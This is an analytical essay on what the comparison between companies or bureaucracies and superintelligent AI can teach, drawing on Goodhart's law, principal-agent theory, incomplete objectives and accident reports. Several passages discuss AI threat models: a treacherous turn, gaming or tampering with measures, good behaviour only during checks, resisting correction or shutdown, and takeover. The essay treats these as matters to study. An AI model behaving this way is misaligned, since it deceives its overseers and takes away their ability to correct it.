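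Companies and government offices have left centuries of records, but nobody has ever observed a superintelligence. The records can give us some weak evidence about superintelligence. Reasoning about superintelligence can only suggest a mechanism that might be at work in, say, a benefits office, and somebody then has to look for evidence of it in the office's files.

### Chiang and Stross

Two science fiction writers made the comparison in December 2017. Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's story of an AI that picks strawberries and improves itself until it covers the earth in strawberry fields. Chiang argued that technologists find this believable because they are used to companies that behave this way. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, for example, it talked people with bad credit into car loans and took the payments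 out of their earnings. The strawberry-picking AI lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He wrote that the people who run companies presumably have insight, but that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. In his view, the technologists who imagined superintelligence had created "a devil in their own image". He was far more worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence.

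The British asylum offices lacked insight in this sense. Most of the decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey had noticed that the offices put output before quality, but the offices kept working the same way. The Home Office has no shareholders or profit motive, so capitalism can't be the whole explanation for this lack of insight.

In *Dude, you broke the future!*, the text of a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Charles Stross (2018) calls corporations very old and very slow AIs. He says he had been writing about the idea since 2010, before he read Chiang's essay. Corporations are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Whatever a company makes, it needs revenue to survive, so Stross thinks instrumental convergence applies to companies too. Regulators restrain companies, but often badly, because most people who understand an industry well enough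 to regulate it come from that industry, and because the law is slow. The European rule on cookie notices arrived in 2011, when websites already had other ways to track their visitors. Uber had been operating for years before the European Court of Justice ruled, about eight years after the company was founded, that it was a taxi service.

Chiang used the comparison to explain a fear, whereas Stross used it to make predictions. He argued that if the law can't keep up with companies, it will do even worse with software. He predicted propaganda aimed at individual voters, fake video that almost anyone would be able to make within ten years, apps that use machine learning to become more addictive, and an app that rewards players for joining violent mobs.

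Stross's forecast about video came true early, but it depends little on the analogy. He based it on face-swapping and speech-synthesis programs that already existed in 2017, and it would have come true even if companies were nothing like AI. The mob app depends on the analogy more, because he imagined its developer as a company maximising something, not a fanatic. One reader asked what company would want its customers to attack people, and another suggested arms manufacturers and prison owners. For anyone studying a government office, the most useful part of the talk is its point about the slowness of regulation. They can measure that slowness without deciding whether a company resembles a mind.

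### Does the likeness refute the danger?

In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) agrees that companies resemble superintelligences but rejects Chiang's conclusion. He compares Chiang's argument to noticing that fusion power plants resemble stars and concluding that nobody will ever build a fusion plant. Alexander considers companies and superintelligences to be optimisation processes, a category that also includes evolution. Evolution optimises for reproduction, capitalism for money and politics for electability. Such a process can contain the knowledge that people value other things without acting on it. The people who make up Facebook know that its users enjoy friendships away from the screen, but nothing rewards the company for using that knowledge. Alexander expects superintelligence to be similar, and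 he counts this as a reason to worry.

Because the category includes politics, it covers the Home Office, which has ministers to please though it has no shareholders. But the category is so broad that it predicts very little about any one office, and Alexander himself warns against taking the comparison too far.

He also objected to Chiang's claim that technologists were projecting their own faults onto machines, arguing that anybody can find resemblances of that kind. In one of his parodies, Einstein thought of stars that suck in everything around them because star physicists suck in university budgets. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on alignment, had also developed the worry about AI before Silicon Valley billionaires took it up.

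Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point. One summarised Chiang as saying that capitalism is dangerous for the kinds of reasons billionaires think AI is dangerous, which implies nothing about whether AI is dangerous. This is right about most of the essay, but Chiang also wrote that the billionaires' fears don't reflect a real threat, arguing that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well turn out to be a mathematician proving theorems too abstract for people to follow. That claim about AI is weak, because instrumental convergence applies to theorem provers too. Chiang later argued directly against an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. So Alexander didn't misread Chiang, but he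 answered the less important part of the essay.

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on alignment, says that calling companies the real danger derails the discussion unless the speaker first shows that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely. This is fair in a debate about superintelligence, but people who came to discuss a benefits office could likewise complain if someone changed the subject to superintelligence.

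*Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an essay in which Chiang asks a better question than he had before, which is how to keep AI from becoming another version of McKinsey, the management consultancy, and helping companies cut costs in ways that make people's lives worse. AI can do this without resembling a company. Indiana's welfare call centres did much the same with telephones and speed targets.

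### The track record

Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that the usual argument for AI risk proves too much, because it also applies to companies. Companies can do things that no individual can, and their goals differ from humanity's. If superhuman ability and different goals were enough for a catastrophe, we should have had one already, so the argument must be missing a step.

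A reply, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects that she chose the wrong organisations, since the American and Chinese governments are far more powerful than any company. The record looks much worse with governments included, because it then covers the Maoist famine that Farrell and Shalizi discuss.

*Do alignment concerns extend to powerful non-AI agents*, a thread on the AI safety forum LessWrong, includes an answer that may supply the missing step. The answer, apparently by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, accepts that institutions have alignment problems but doubts that the specific arguments about AI, or the techniques for dealing with it, carry over to them. He thinks much of the difficulty with AI comes from the way developers build it, by searching for policies (ways of behaving) that do well in practice, and that much of the hope comes from techniques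 that seem specific to AI. He also thinks institutions tend to be weak when they act against an interest that their constituents share. For example, a company that set out to kill everybody would soon have trouble finding staff.

The point about search applies to bureaucracies better than Christiano allows. An agency that promotes the managers with the best figures also selects what does well in practice, often without knowing why. But it makes only a few such choices a year, while training adjusts a model an enormous number of times, so the agency has far fewer chances to arrive at something strange.

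Christiano's point about shared interests is persuasive about extinction but much less so about benefits. Everybody has an interest in not being killed, but only a few people lose food stamps because they can't hear a telephone interview, and the other constituents may never learn of it. The veterans and asylum seekers were minorities too, so the weakness he relies on did little to protect them. The famine is a harder case for him because it hurt a large part of the population, yet the state was still strong enough to take the grain.

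In another forum discussion, a commenter compared AI with the US Federal Reserve, which pursues maximum employment and stable prices more or less within legal and ethical bounds. The commenter argued that if somebody built an AI that did the Federal Reserve's job and behaved no worse, people would say that alignment was solved. The right comparison is with an AI that has the same powers, because a weaker system has fewer chances to do harm.

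This is a good answer to the slogan that companies are already misaligned superintelligences. But only something monstrous would fail the Federal Reserve test. The British asylum offices could easily pass it, no matter how many of their decisions fell short of the quality standard.

### Bureaucracy as a way to control AI

If institutions behave comparatively well, perhaps AI developers should copy them. One proposal draws on the German sociologist Max Weber, who described bureaucracy in its ideal form, with fixed areas of responsibility, a hierarchy of offices, general rules that officials can learn, and trained staff each handling a narrow task. Bureaucracies already direct large numbers of intelligent agents, namely people, and AI agents could fill the same posts. Each AI agent would need training and certification for its task, and its superiors would give it more authority only after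 it had done well.

Iterated distillation and amplification is another way alignment researchers have borrowed from bureaucracy. As a contributor to the LessWrong thread describes it, developers build a very good imitator of a person, organise many copies of it into a giant bureaucracy, build a new system that imitates the whole bureaucracy, and repeat.

Critics of the Weberian proposal replied that bureaucracies are notorious for Goodhart's law, in which pursuing a measure undermines the goal it was meant to track. One cited Robert Moses, who rose through New York's public agencies and rebuilt much of the city in ways that helped affluent white residents at the expense of others. The critic argued that a scheme for controlling advanced AI should at least have been able to control Moses.

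Weber called bureaucracy an instrument of precision that any political or economic interest can use once it gains control. Alignment researchers make a similar claim about AI, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently. Weber died in 1920, so we can understand this about bureaucracies without thinking about superintelligence.

### Staff and software

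Many of the differences that Arbital lists between companies and superintelligences exist because companies consist of people. Even a tobacco company's employees would object to being turned into paperclips. An executive may refuse to commit a crime that would profit the company but send the executive to prison. A commenter on the forum version of Grace's essay, *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case*, adds that large conspiracies inside companies tend to leak, while an AI has no trouble coordinating with itself. In the LessWrong thread, one contributor wrote that being built out of people "helps a lot" with alignment. When somebody objected that groups of people are already badly misaligned, the contributor agreed, since the claim was only that it helps.

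The fear of a system that sacrifices everyone, including its own parts, therefore doesn't apply to an office. Reward hacking can still happen there, because it only requires staff who want to keep their jobs. The comparison also draws attention to staff who object or talk to auditors, as the veterans' agency's workers did. They are a safeguard that managers may not know they have. If the agency had used a program to rate the claims, the auditors would have had to work out for themselves that the deadline was to blame.

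People also limit how clever an organisation can be. Bostrom distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, and companies come closest to the collective kind, according to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent*. Miles built a toy model of how much adding people helps with a task they can't divide up, such as thinking of a strategy. Suppose the quality of each person's idea follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, and the group adopts the best idea. The adopted idea then averages about 111 for two people, 150 for a hundred and 165 for a thousand. (Miles read lower figures off his simulation, roughly 125 and 135 for the two larger groups, but they also flatten out.) For large groups, the gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of people.

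Even this overestimates real organisations, as Miles points out, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas and somebody has to recognise the best one. Likewise, a caseworker may see exactly what is wrong with a target, but the office will change it only if someone with authority understands the objection.

Miles compares speeds using two terms from computer networking, throughput (the amount of work a system completes in a given time) and latency (how long a single item takes). A company can raise its throughput by hiring, but it can't react faster than the people in it, and it usually reacts more slowly. Miles thinks this slowness is a big part of why governments can control companies at all.

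He assumed for simplicity that companies don't use AI, because otherwise the problem becomes recursive. But many offices now use automated systems, and the difference in speed then matters a great deal. Suppose a court takes six months to correct a misreading of the rules. By then, a caseworker who makes 2.7 decisions a week will have decided about 70 cases under the wrong reading, while a program that handles 10,000 cases a week will have decided 260,000. The safety literature's warning about systems that act faster than people can correct them therefore applies to the software, even when the organisation using it is still slow.

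Arbital points out that an AI could run many perfectly coordinated copies of itself, while a company has to hire people and get them to understand one another. This warning applies to ordinary software too. When Dutch officials awarded student grants by hand, each could be arbitrary in their own way, but the computer applied one mistaken reading of the rules to every student until a court rejected it.

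Copying also makes AI easier to test. Developers can run a model through the same scenario a thousand times, changing one detail each time. Nobody can copy an asylum office, and its staff would remember earlier tests. Managers could plant test claims, but far fewer of them, and staff would start to watch for them.

### One goal or several

Unlike the paperclip maker, companies have several goals, as Stross noticed: making or selling their products, earning a profit, expanding, and doing what whoever is in charge wants. This difference matters because some of the theory about advanced AI rests on coherence theorems, which prove that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a single quantity. Arbital notes that companies don't meet these consistency conditions.

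An organisation can have inconsistent preferences even if everyone in it is consistent. For example, three managers might vote on priorities. The first ranks speed above accuracy and accuracy above economy. The second ranks accuracy first, then economy, then speed, and the third ranks economy first, then speed, then accuracy. As a group, they prefer speed to accuracy, accuracy to economy, and economy to speed, each by two votes to one. No score can represent these preferences, because speed would have to score higher than itself.

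For an office like this, economists' principal-agent theory is a better starting point than theorems about maximisers, which don't apply. The theory allows the people in an organisation to have different aims, and it may be pointless to ask what the office itself wants. The lesson about proxies still applies, because it only requires staff to respond to whatever managers reward, as the Home Office's caseworkers did.

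### Consent and shutdown

Safety researchers expect an advanced AI to try to survive, and companies do too. But Arbital observes that companies don't do everything they can to survive, and that some executives are lazy in the face of competition. Stross reports that a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, lasted 60 years in the 1950s and lasts less than 20 now. A company fails when enough customers or lenders stop dealing with it. An asylum office depends instead on the consent of ministers and taxpayers, and the people whose cases it decides can't go to a competitor.

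Weber thought a mature bureaucracy was almost indestructible, partly because officials have an interest in keeping it going and partly because the public comes to depend on their specialised work, so that chaos follows if that work stops. The American cuts of 2025 showed that a determined government can get rid of officials quickly, but not that it can do without their work.

*My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk* applies similar reasoning to AI. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, so unplugging it might be harder than unplugging the New York Stock Exchange. On this account, the model wouldn't have to defend itself, because its owners and users would defend it.

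*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that institutions built on AGI could preserve a set of goals perfectly and pursue them for millions of years. No office today comes close, partly because its staff retire and their successors interpret the rules differently. Ordinary software applies its rules the same way until somebody changes it, though a court or legislature can still order the change.

The worry that an AI would be hard to shut down also applies to office software if the obstacle is dependence, because an office can depend on software that has no goal of its own. Once the Dutch student grants office had lost its case managers, it would have struggled to switch off the computer and go back to deciding cases by hand. Before buying such a system, a department could find out who would do the work if the system had to stop, and how long it would take to train them.

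## Formal models of delegation and the limits of transfer

The strongest argument for transfer is that a theorem holds for anything that meets its assumptions, whereas a comparison between companies and AI depends on how alike the two are. Economists and AI researchers have proved several results about an agent that pursues an incomplete version of what its principal wants, and none of the proofs assumes that the agent is intelligent. If the conditions hold, an incomplete objective causes harm whether the agent is a clerk, a department, a program or a superintelligence. Applying such a result to a benefits office only requires checking that the office meets the conditions.

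### Paying for part of a job

Many employees receive a fixed wage, although economic theory used to predict that employers would tie pay to output wherever they could measure it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this by pointing out that most jobs have several parts. Performance pay encourages people to work harder, but it also shifts their attention from some parts of the job to others. Critics of paying teachers by test scores, for example, feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and writing.

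In the simplest version of the model, a contractor remodeling a house divides effort between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and taking care over details, which the homeowner can't. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor finds an hour of either equally burdensome, that people will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and that the job is worthless if nobody takes any care. For a fixed wage, the contractor does that amount of work and divides it as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for finishing on time, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on care, so all the effort goes into speed and the job is worthless. If the homeowner can offer only a fixed sum plus a constant rate for measured performance, the best rate is therefore zero.

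This extreme result depends on effort moving freely between the two tasks. If taking care also made the work go faster, a bonus for speed would be more useful. In general, the harder it is to measure the other work competing for someone's attention, the less an employer should reward the part that is easy to measure.

Besides changing pay, employers can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the remaining tasks into another with weak ones. An asylum office could set targets for the staff who schedule interviews and collect documents, and none for the staff who decide cases. Employers can also restrict what else people do at work. Holmstrom and Milgrom predict that a salesperson on commission will be freer to attend to personal business during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already keeps the salesperson selling. Some of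 the rigid rules people mock in bureaucracies may therefore be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from private firms. Electronics companies, for instance, tended to employ their own sales staff instead of independent agents where they had trouble measuring an individual's sales. Still, anyone who had applied the theory to the veterans' agency in 2013 would have argued against a strict deadline until the agency could also measure whether its ratings were correct.

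### Objectives as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied this kind of economics to AI. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. An agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if the peas are rotten or a hurricane destroys the crop. People who design rewards for AI face the same obstacles. They can't think of every circumstance, they have limited time, and they don't know how to express some goals in a form a program can learn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

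Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield return to Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room. A person hired to do the same job would walk around the vase even if her contract didn't mention it, because law and custom supply the missing term. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. The robot has only the written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming a community's values into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, so they want AI that can consult the norms around it, as the worker does.

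This idea is useful to an office that is replacing staff with software. An official can make an exception that no rule mentions, as Dutch prosecutors once could with traffic fines, but a program with fixed rules can't. Implied terms also need somebody to enforce them. British asylum caseworkers knew that their decisions should be sound, but output targets still took priority. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms since 2018. A current one can easily explain why it shouldn't break a vase, but it is harder to know whether it will act on that knowledge.

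Some lessons about human agents don't carry over to AI. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that bonuses and fines work because people care about money, which an AI agent may not. Incentives also address disloyalty, but AI agents often fail through incompetence, as when one handling customer service misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case. People can fail this way too, as the hastily trained asylum caseworkers did.

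Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, think the problems of delegating to humans and to AI are more similar than they look. Economists usually take a worker's goals as given and adjust the rewards, while AI developers choose the goals themselves. But managers also try to change what their staff care about, and programmers often have to work around systems they can't redesign.

### One office and two tasks

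A hypothetical office has 100 units of effort a week, and each unit can close one case or check one decision. The true value of its work is ln(cases closed) + ln(decisions checked), where ln is the natural logarithm. Each extra closure therefore adds less value than the one before, and no number of closures can make up for having no checks. The office starts with 20 closures and 20 checks, which leaves 60 units idle. Its managers then begin to reward only closures.

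| Stage | Cases closed | Decisions checked | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 5.99 |
| No idle capacity left | 80 | 20 | 7.38 |
| Hardly any checking | 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| Almost no checking at all | 99.99 | 0.01 | about 0 |

The reward works well at first because the extra closures come from idle capacity and cost nothing. Once the office is fully busy, it can close another case only by giving up a check. At 80 and 20, one more closure adds about 1/80 to the true value while the lost check removes about 1/20, four times as much. The exchange gets worse from there. A manager who watches only the closures sees improvement at every stage, including the last, where a 1% rise in closures wipes out all the value that was left. Mild pressure on the target would have stopped somewhere near 80. (The best the office could do is 50 and 50, worth 7.82.)

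Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result of this kind. In their model a human cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot has an objective that leaves out at least one of them. They assume the following:

- The human prefers more of every attribute, and the robot prefers more of every attribute that its objective mentions.
- Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all keep rising together.
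- The robot eventually pushes its own objective as high as it can go.
- Anyone who changes the world far enough in any direction reaches a state that is either impossible or bad. In mathematical terms, the possible states that reach any given level of utility form a compact set, which here means closed and bounded.
- At least one neglected attribute can fall far enough to do serious damage.

Under these assumptions, the human's utility eventually falls below any given level and stays there, whichever attributes the designer includes in the objective, as long as at least one is missing, and whatever method the robot uses to pursue it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that compactness is necessary. Without it, the robot can pursue some incomplete objectives to the limit while the human's utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The imaginary office meets the assumptions if each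 task is measured by the logarithm of the work done on it, which falls without limit as the work approaches zero.

The theorem doesn't imply that every proxy fails. If the office's true value were simply closures plus checks, a check would always be worth as much as a closure, and the office could go from 20 of each to 100 closures and no checks while its value rose from 40 to 100. The theorem assumes that neglected work becomes more valuable as less of it is done, which is plausible for checking decisions but much less so for, say, printing reports.

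Requiring a minimum amount of the neglected work also prevents the worst outcome. If a law required the original office to check five decisions a week, the office would end at 95 and 5, worth 6.16, which is slightly better than where it began. It would break even at just over four checks.

### Reviews, speed and whose value counts

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then ask how the human could avoid the loss. If the robot has to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, any gain on its objective is a real gain. In the office, nobody could then take staff off checking, and the office would stop at 80 and 20. This is difficult because somebody has to protect many things without a list of them.

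The human could also review the results regularly and change the objective. Even this doesn't help against the worst possible robot, which might destroy a great deal of something the objective leaves out for a tiny gain, so the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which doesn't sacrifice anything it could have spared. An efficient office uses its idle capacity before it drops any checks. A real office might not, since skipping a check is easier than reorganising idle staff. It could go straight from 20 and 20 to 39 and 1, and its value would fall from 5.99 to 3.66 without rising first.

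With an efficient robot, the human can reward whatever matters most at the moment. At 80 and 20 that is checking, so the managers reward checks instead, and effort moves back to checking. They switch again if the office goes past 50 and 50, and its value rises towards 7.82. This works only if the office changes slowly compared with the reviews. If it went from 80 and 20 to 1 and 99 before a review, it would be worth 4.60, the same as when it neglected checking. An organisation can therefore lose value by speeding up its work without speeding up its reviews, even if nothing in it has become cleverer.

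However, the human in the model sees every attribute at each review, including those missing from the objective. Many offices leave quality out of their targets because it is hard to observe, and a manager who can't see it won't know when to change the target. The model also assumes that the robot doesn't interfere with the reviews, but people who report on their own work have ample opportunity to interfere.

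The model also has only one human, with a single scale of value. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, traces misalignment to the objective, what the principals can know, and whose interests count. Whose interests count can completely change the verdict on the office. Suppose a minister cares a tenth as much about checks, so the value to the minister is ln(cases closed) + 0.1 × ln(decisions checked). This is 3.30 at the start, 4.68 at 80 and 20, and 4.60 at 99 and 1. When checks fall from 20 to 1, the minister loses almost nothing and is still far better off than before the target, but the people whose cases the office decides lose nearly all their protection against mistakes. Korinek and Balwit would say that the office has direct alignment, because it serves whoever operates it, but lacks social alignment, which takes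 account of everyone it affects.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Running down unmeasured work is only one of the things people mean by Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- Regressional Goodhart happens because a measure is partly luck. Suppose caseworkers' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of five points, and the error in measuring it does too. If both follow normal distributions, a caseworker who scores 20 points above average is really about 10 points above, on average.
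- Extremal Goodhart happens when pressure pushes the measure beyond the range in which it used to work. Among caseworkers who spend between two and six hours on a file, the faster ones may be more experienced and more accurate. Somebody who spends ten minutes on it hasn't read it.
- Causal Goodhart happens when a manager changes the measure in a way that bypasses the goal. A short list of old claims usually indicates a well-run office, but the veterans' agency shortened its list by removing unfinished claims.
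- Adversarial Goodhart happens when somebody with different aims exploits the measure, as the owners of Chicago's grain elevators did with the grading rules.

Only the adversarial kind of Goodhart effect requires a second party with its own aims. A manager can produce the regressional kind alone by promoting whoever has the best figures, and an investigator who assumes that somebody cheated will then look for the wrong cause.

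The remedies also differ. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the regressional kind as the easiest to beat, because people can statistically discount high scores. Manheim and Garrabrant think nobody can avoid it. Both are right, since discounting corrects a manager's expectations but doesn't reveal which high scorers were lucky. *Embedded Agency* treats the extremal kind as more worrying, because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

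Pressure on a measure can be wasted or do harm, depending partly on the pattern of the measure's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these outcomes the weak and strong forms of the law, and prove that the difference depends on how often very large errors occur. Harm is more likely when the errors have a long tail, meaning that extreme ones are relatively common. An office that selects the highest-scoring applications should therefore worry less about a program that is often slightly wrong than about one that occasionally gives a hopeless application a perfect score.

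### The objection from discontinuity

In these models, strong agents differ from weak ones only in degree. Many people who fear superintelligence think there is a deeper difference. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and stops cooperating when they no longer can. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, predicted a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems begin to work very well in areas far beyond their training but their alignment doesn't extend to those areas. In a later post, Soares wrote that the turn would probably break many of the alignment properties a system already had. Others think alignment generalises farther than capabilities do. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely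 people will supervise AI.

If Bostrom and Soares are right, good behaviour by weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones. But theories about strong systems may not apply to weak ones either. No benefits office will go through a sharp left turn, so before applying a theory of what happens after the turn to an office, anyone who believes in the turn would have to show that the mechanism in question doesn't depend on whatever changes at the turn.

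The theorem about incomplete objectives covers weak and strong agents alike. It is consistent to believe that bad targets do harm at every level of ability and that some other dangers appear only in the most capable systems. It is less safe to assume that failures always carry over from weak systems to strong ones, even if successes don't. For example, a more capable customer service agent would misstate the company's policy less often.

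The theorem is also weaker evidence about superintelligence than it may appear. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if something pursued it to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true. They ask what a mathematical model would have to include before it could test the usual argument, just as a model that tests whether a rocket will miss the Moon has to let the Moon move. Their main conditions are roughly these:

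- The model can't treat things like happiness or harm as basic labels, because the argument depends on how hard they are to define.
- The agent has to be able to take apart almost anything in its surroundings.
- Extinction has to be a possible outcome.
- The agent needs some way around restrictions, such as manipulating others, copying itself, tampering with the restriction, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.
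- Whoever builds the model has to have tried to make it reasonably accurate.

A proof also requires a model simple enough to solve. Each condition makes such a model harder to build, and Kovarik and colleagues suspect that current scientific methods may be unable to detect the risk, if it is real.

The imaginary office doesn't meet most of these conditions. Its closures and checks are basic labels, and it can't persuade the finance ministry to grant it a 101st unit of effort. The general model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also starts from a given list of attributes and a fixed limit on resources. Those are reasonable simplifications for an office with an annual budget, but a superintelligence might find resources that the model leaves out or remove the people who could change its objective. So although the theorem was written about powerful robots, it describes an office better than it describes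 the machine in Bostrom's book.

### Which threats need great capability

The threat models in the safety literature differ widely in what they demand of the agent.

| Threat model | What it requires | Where it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favours luck as well as quality | A ranking | Any office that ranks staff or cases |
| Effort moves to the work that counts | An agent that responds to rewards | Staff, contractors, learned models |
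| Somebody tampers with the measure | Access to the measure and a reason to change it | Staff, managers, AI agents |
| Good behaviour lasts only during checks | The ability to tell when a check is happening | Staff, contractors, AI agents |
| The agent prevents people from correcting it | Influence over its supervisors | Powerful organisations, advanced AI |
| Alignment breaks as abilities suddenly grow | A leap far beyond earlier abilities | Advanced AI |
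| The agent takes control from everybody | Abilities far above those of people and their institutions | Superintelligence |

Bostrom's treacherous turn combines two ideas. An agent behaves well until its position is secure, and by then it can defeat everyone who might object. Only the second requires great capability, since an ordinary employee on probation can work hard until the job is secure. Someone investigating a benefits office can therefore borrow the idea that good behaviour during an inspection proves little, without assuming that the office could defeat its critics.

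Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield divide AI systems more simply, into weakly and strongly strategic. A weakly strategic system has a reward that differs from what people want, so it may do well at their expense. A strongly strategic system might also rewrite its reward, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018 they regarded lessons about strongly strategic AI as speculative. But officials have always been able to withhold information from their superiors and lobby for easier targets, so in this respect office staff resemble strongly strategic AI more than the simple robots of 2018 did. A program that applies fixed rules isn't even weakly strategic.

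Economists already had models of strategic officials, including one by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997) that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to get one's choice carried out. If a superior has the right to overrule an agent and knows enough to do it, the agent has less reason to learn about the job. The superior may therefore do better by staying uninformed. A safety researcher would want the superior to know as much as possible, which is probably right for an office that handles asylum claims, despite this drawback of supervision.

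### What economists had already worked out

Most of the ideas in this section that apply to offices are older than the research on AI. In 1956 Ridgway described the harm that measures do. The economist Charles Goodhart stated his law in 1975, when writing about monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant note that Campbell's law, on the corruption of social indicators, arguably came first. Steven Kerr's article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite, also appeared in 1975. By 1991 Holmstrom and Milgrom had formally explained why an office shouldn't pay for closures when it can't measure checking, and had proposed several remedies. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield openly acknowledge that they draw on this earlier work. Their purpose was to bring economics and contract law to AI researchers.

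The AI work did add to the economic models. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model requires knowing the worker's cost of effort, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the agent as a black box and identify exactly when an incomplete objective can do unlimited harm. Their model also follows the agent over time, so it can explain how a target might help for a while and then do damage, and why the speed of reviews matters. Manheim and Garrabrant separated mechanisms that people had been calling by one name. This work didn't require a detailed picture of superintelligence, but concern about very strong optimisation gave these researchers a reason to ask what happens at the limit.

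An office can't use either model to find its own turning point, which falls at 80 closures in the example only because of the numbers chosen. But the models lead to different predictions about an office with idle capacity. If effort moves as freely as Holmstrom and Milgrom assume, checking should collapse as soon as managers introduce a bonus for closures. If the office is efficient in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, checking should hold steady until the idle capacity runs out, and the same bonus should do more damage in an office that was already fully busy. Somebody could test this by auditing a random sample of decisions every month, starting before the bonus, in both fully busy offices and offices with idle capacity.

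## Safety vocabulary tested against accident reports

The models of delegation predict what happens when their assumptions hold, but an accident investigator starts with wreckage and statements. The way to find out whether safety terms help with that work is to try them on real accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) did this with three of the five problems on the 2016 list (safe exploration, negative side effects and scalable oversight). They looked for real cases that matched each definition and asked what the definition left out.

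### Two fatal crashes

Raji and Dobbe chose two car crashes as cases for safe exploration. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber hired people to sit in such cars while it collected data for its algorithms. On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driving system hit a truck near Williston, Florida, killing the driver. Tesla collected its data from cars that customers had bought.

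The term fits because both companies were learning on public roads, where a mistake can kill people who never agreed to take part. But Amodei and colleagues had in mind a robot that tries risky actions to learn, whereas in Arizona and Florida the companies chose to take the risk.

Journalists concentrated on what the software had missed. Uber's software didn't identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and Tesla's didn't distinguish the white side of the truck from the sky. Robustness to distributional shift, another of the five problems, seems to describe these errors better than safe exploration, but Raji and Dobbe didn't try it. By Raji and Dobbe's account, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, cared more about the safeguards around the software.

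Uber's operator had been looking at a phone throughout the trip. Managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved, but the NTSB found that they "rarely did so", and criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Safety researchers' term "absent supervision" doesn't describe this lapse well, because it suggests that nobody had planned for an inattentive operator. "Scalable oversight" doesn't either, because Uber could easily make the checks and mostly didn't.

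The Tesla gave no collision warning and didn't brake. The driver could have taken over at any moment, so the car had what safety researchers call safe interruptibility. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is evidently the same crash. Autopilot was on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. He had used the system for months and posted videos praising it. Being able to stop a machine is little help if it works well enough, for long enough, that the person stops watching. The NTSB called this overreliance on automation and faulted the way Autopilot checked that drivers were paying attention.

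Raji and Dobbe conclude that people's failure to engage with the safeguards mattered more than how the safeguards were engineered. That is a reasonable reading, though they don't discuss the headline of the NTSB's press release on the Tesla crash, which began with "driver errors".

### A privacy lawsuit and a cancer adviser

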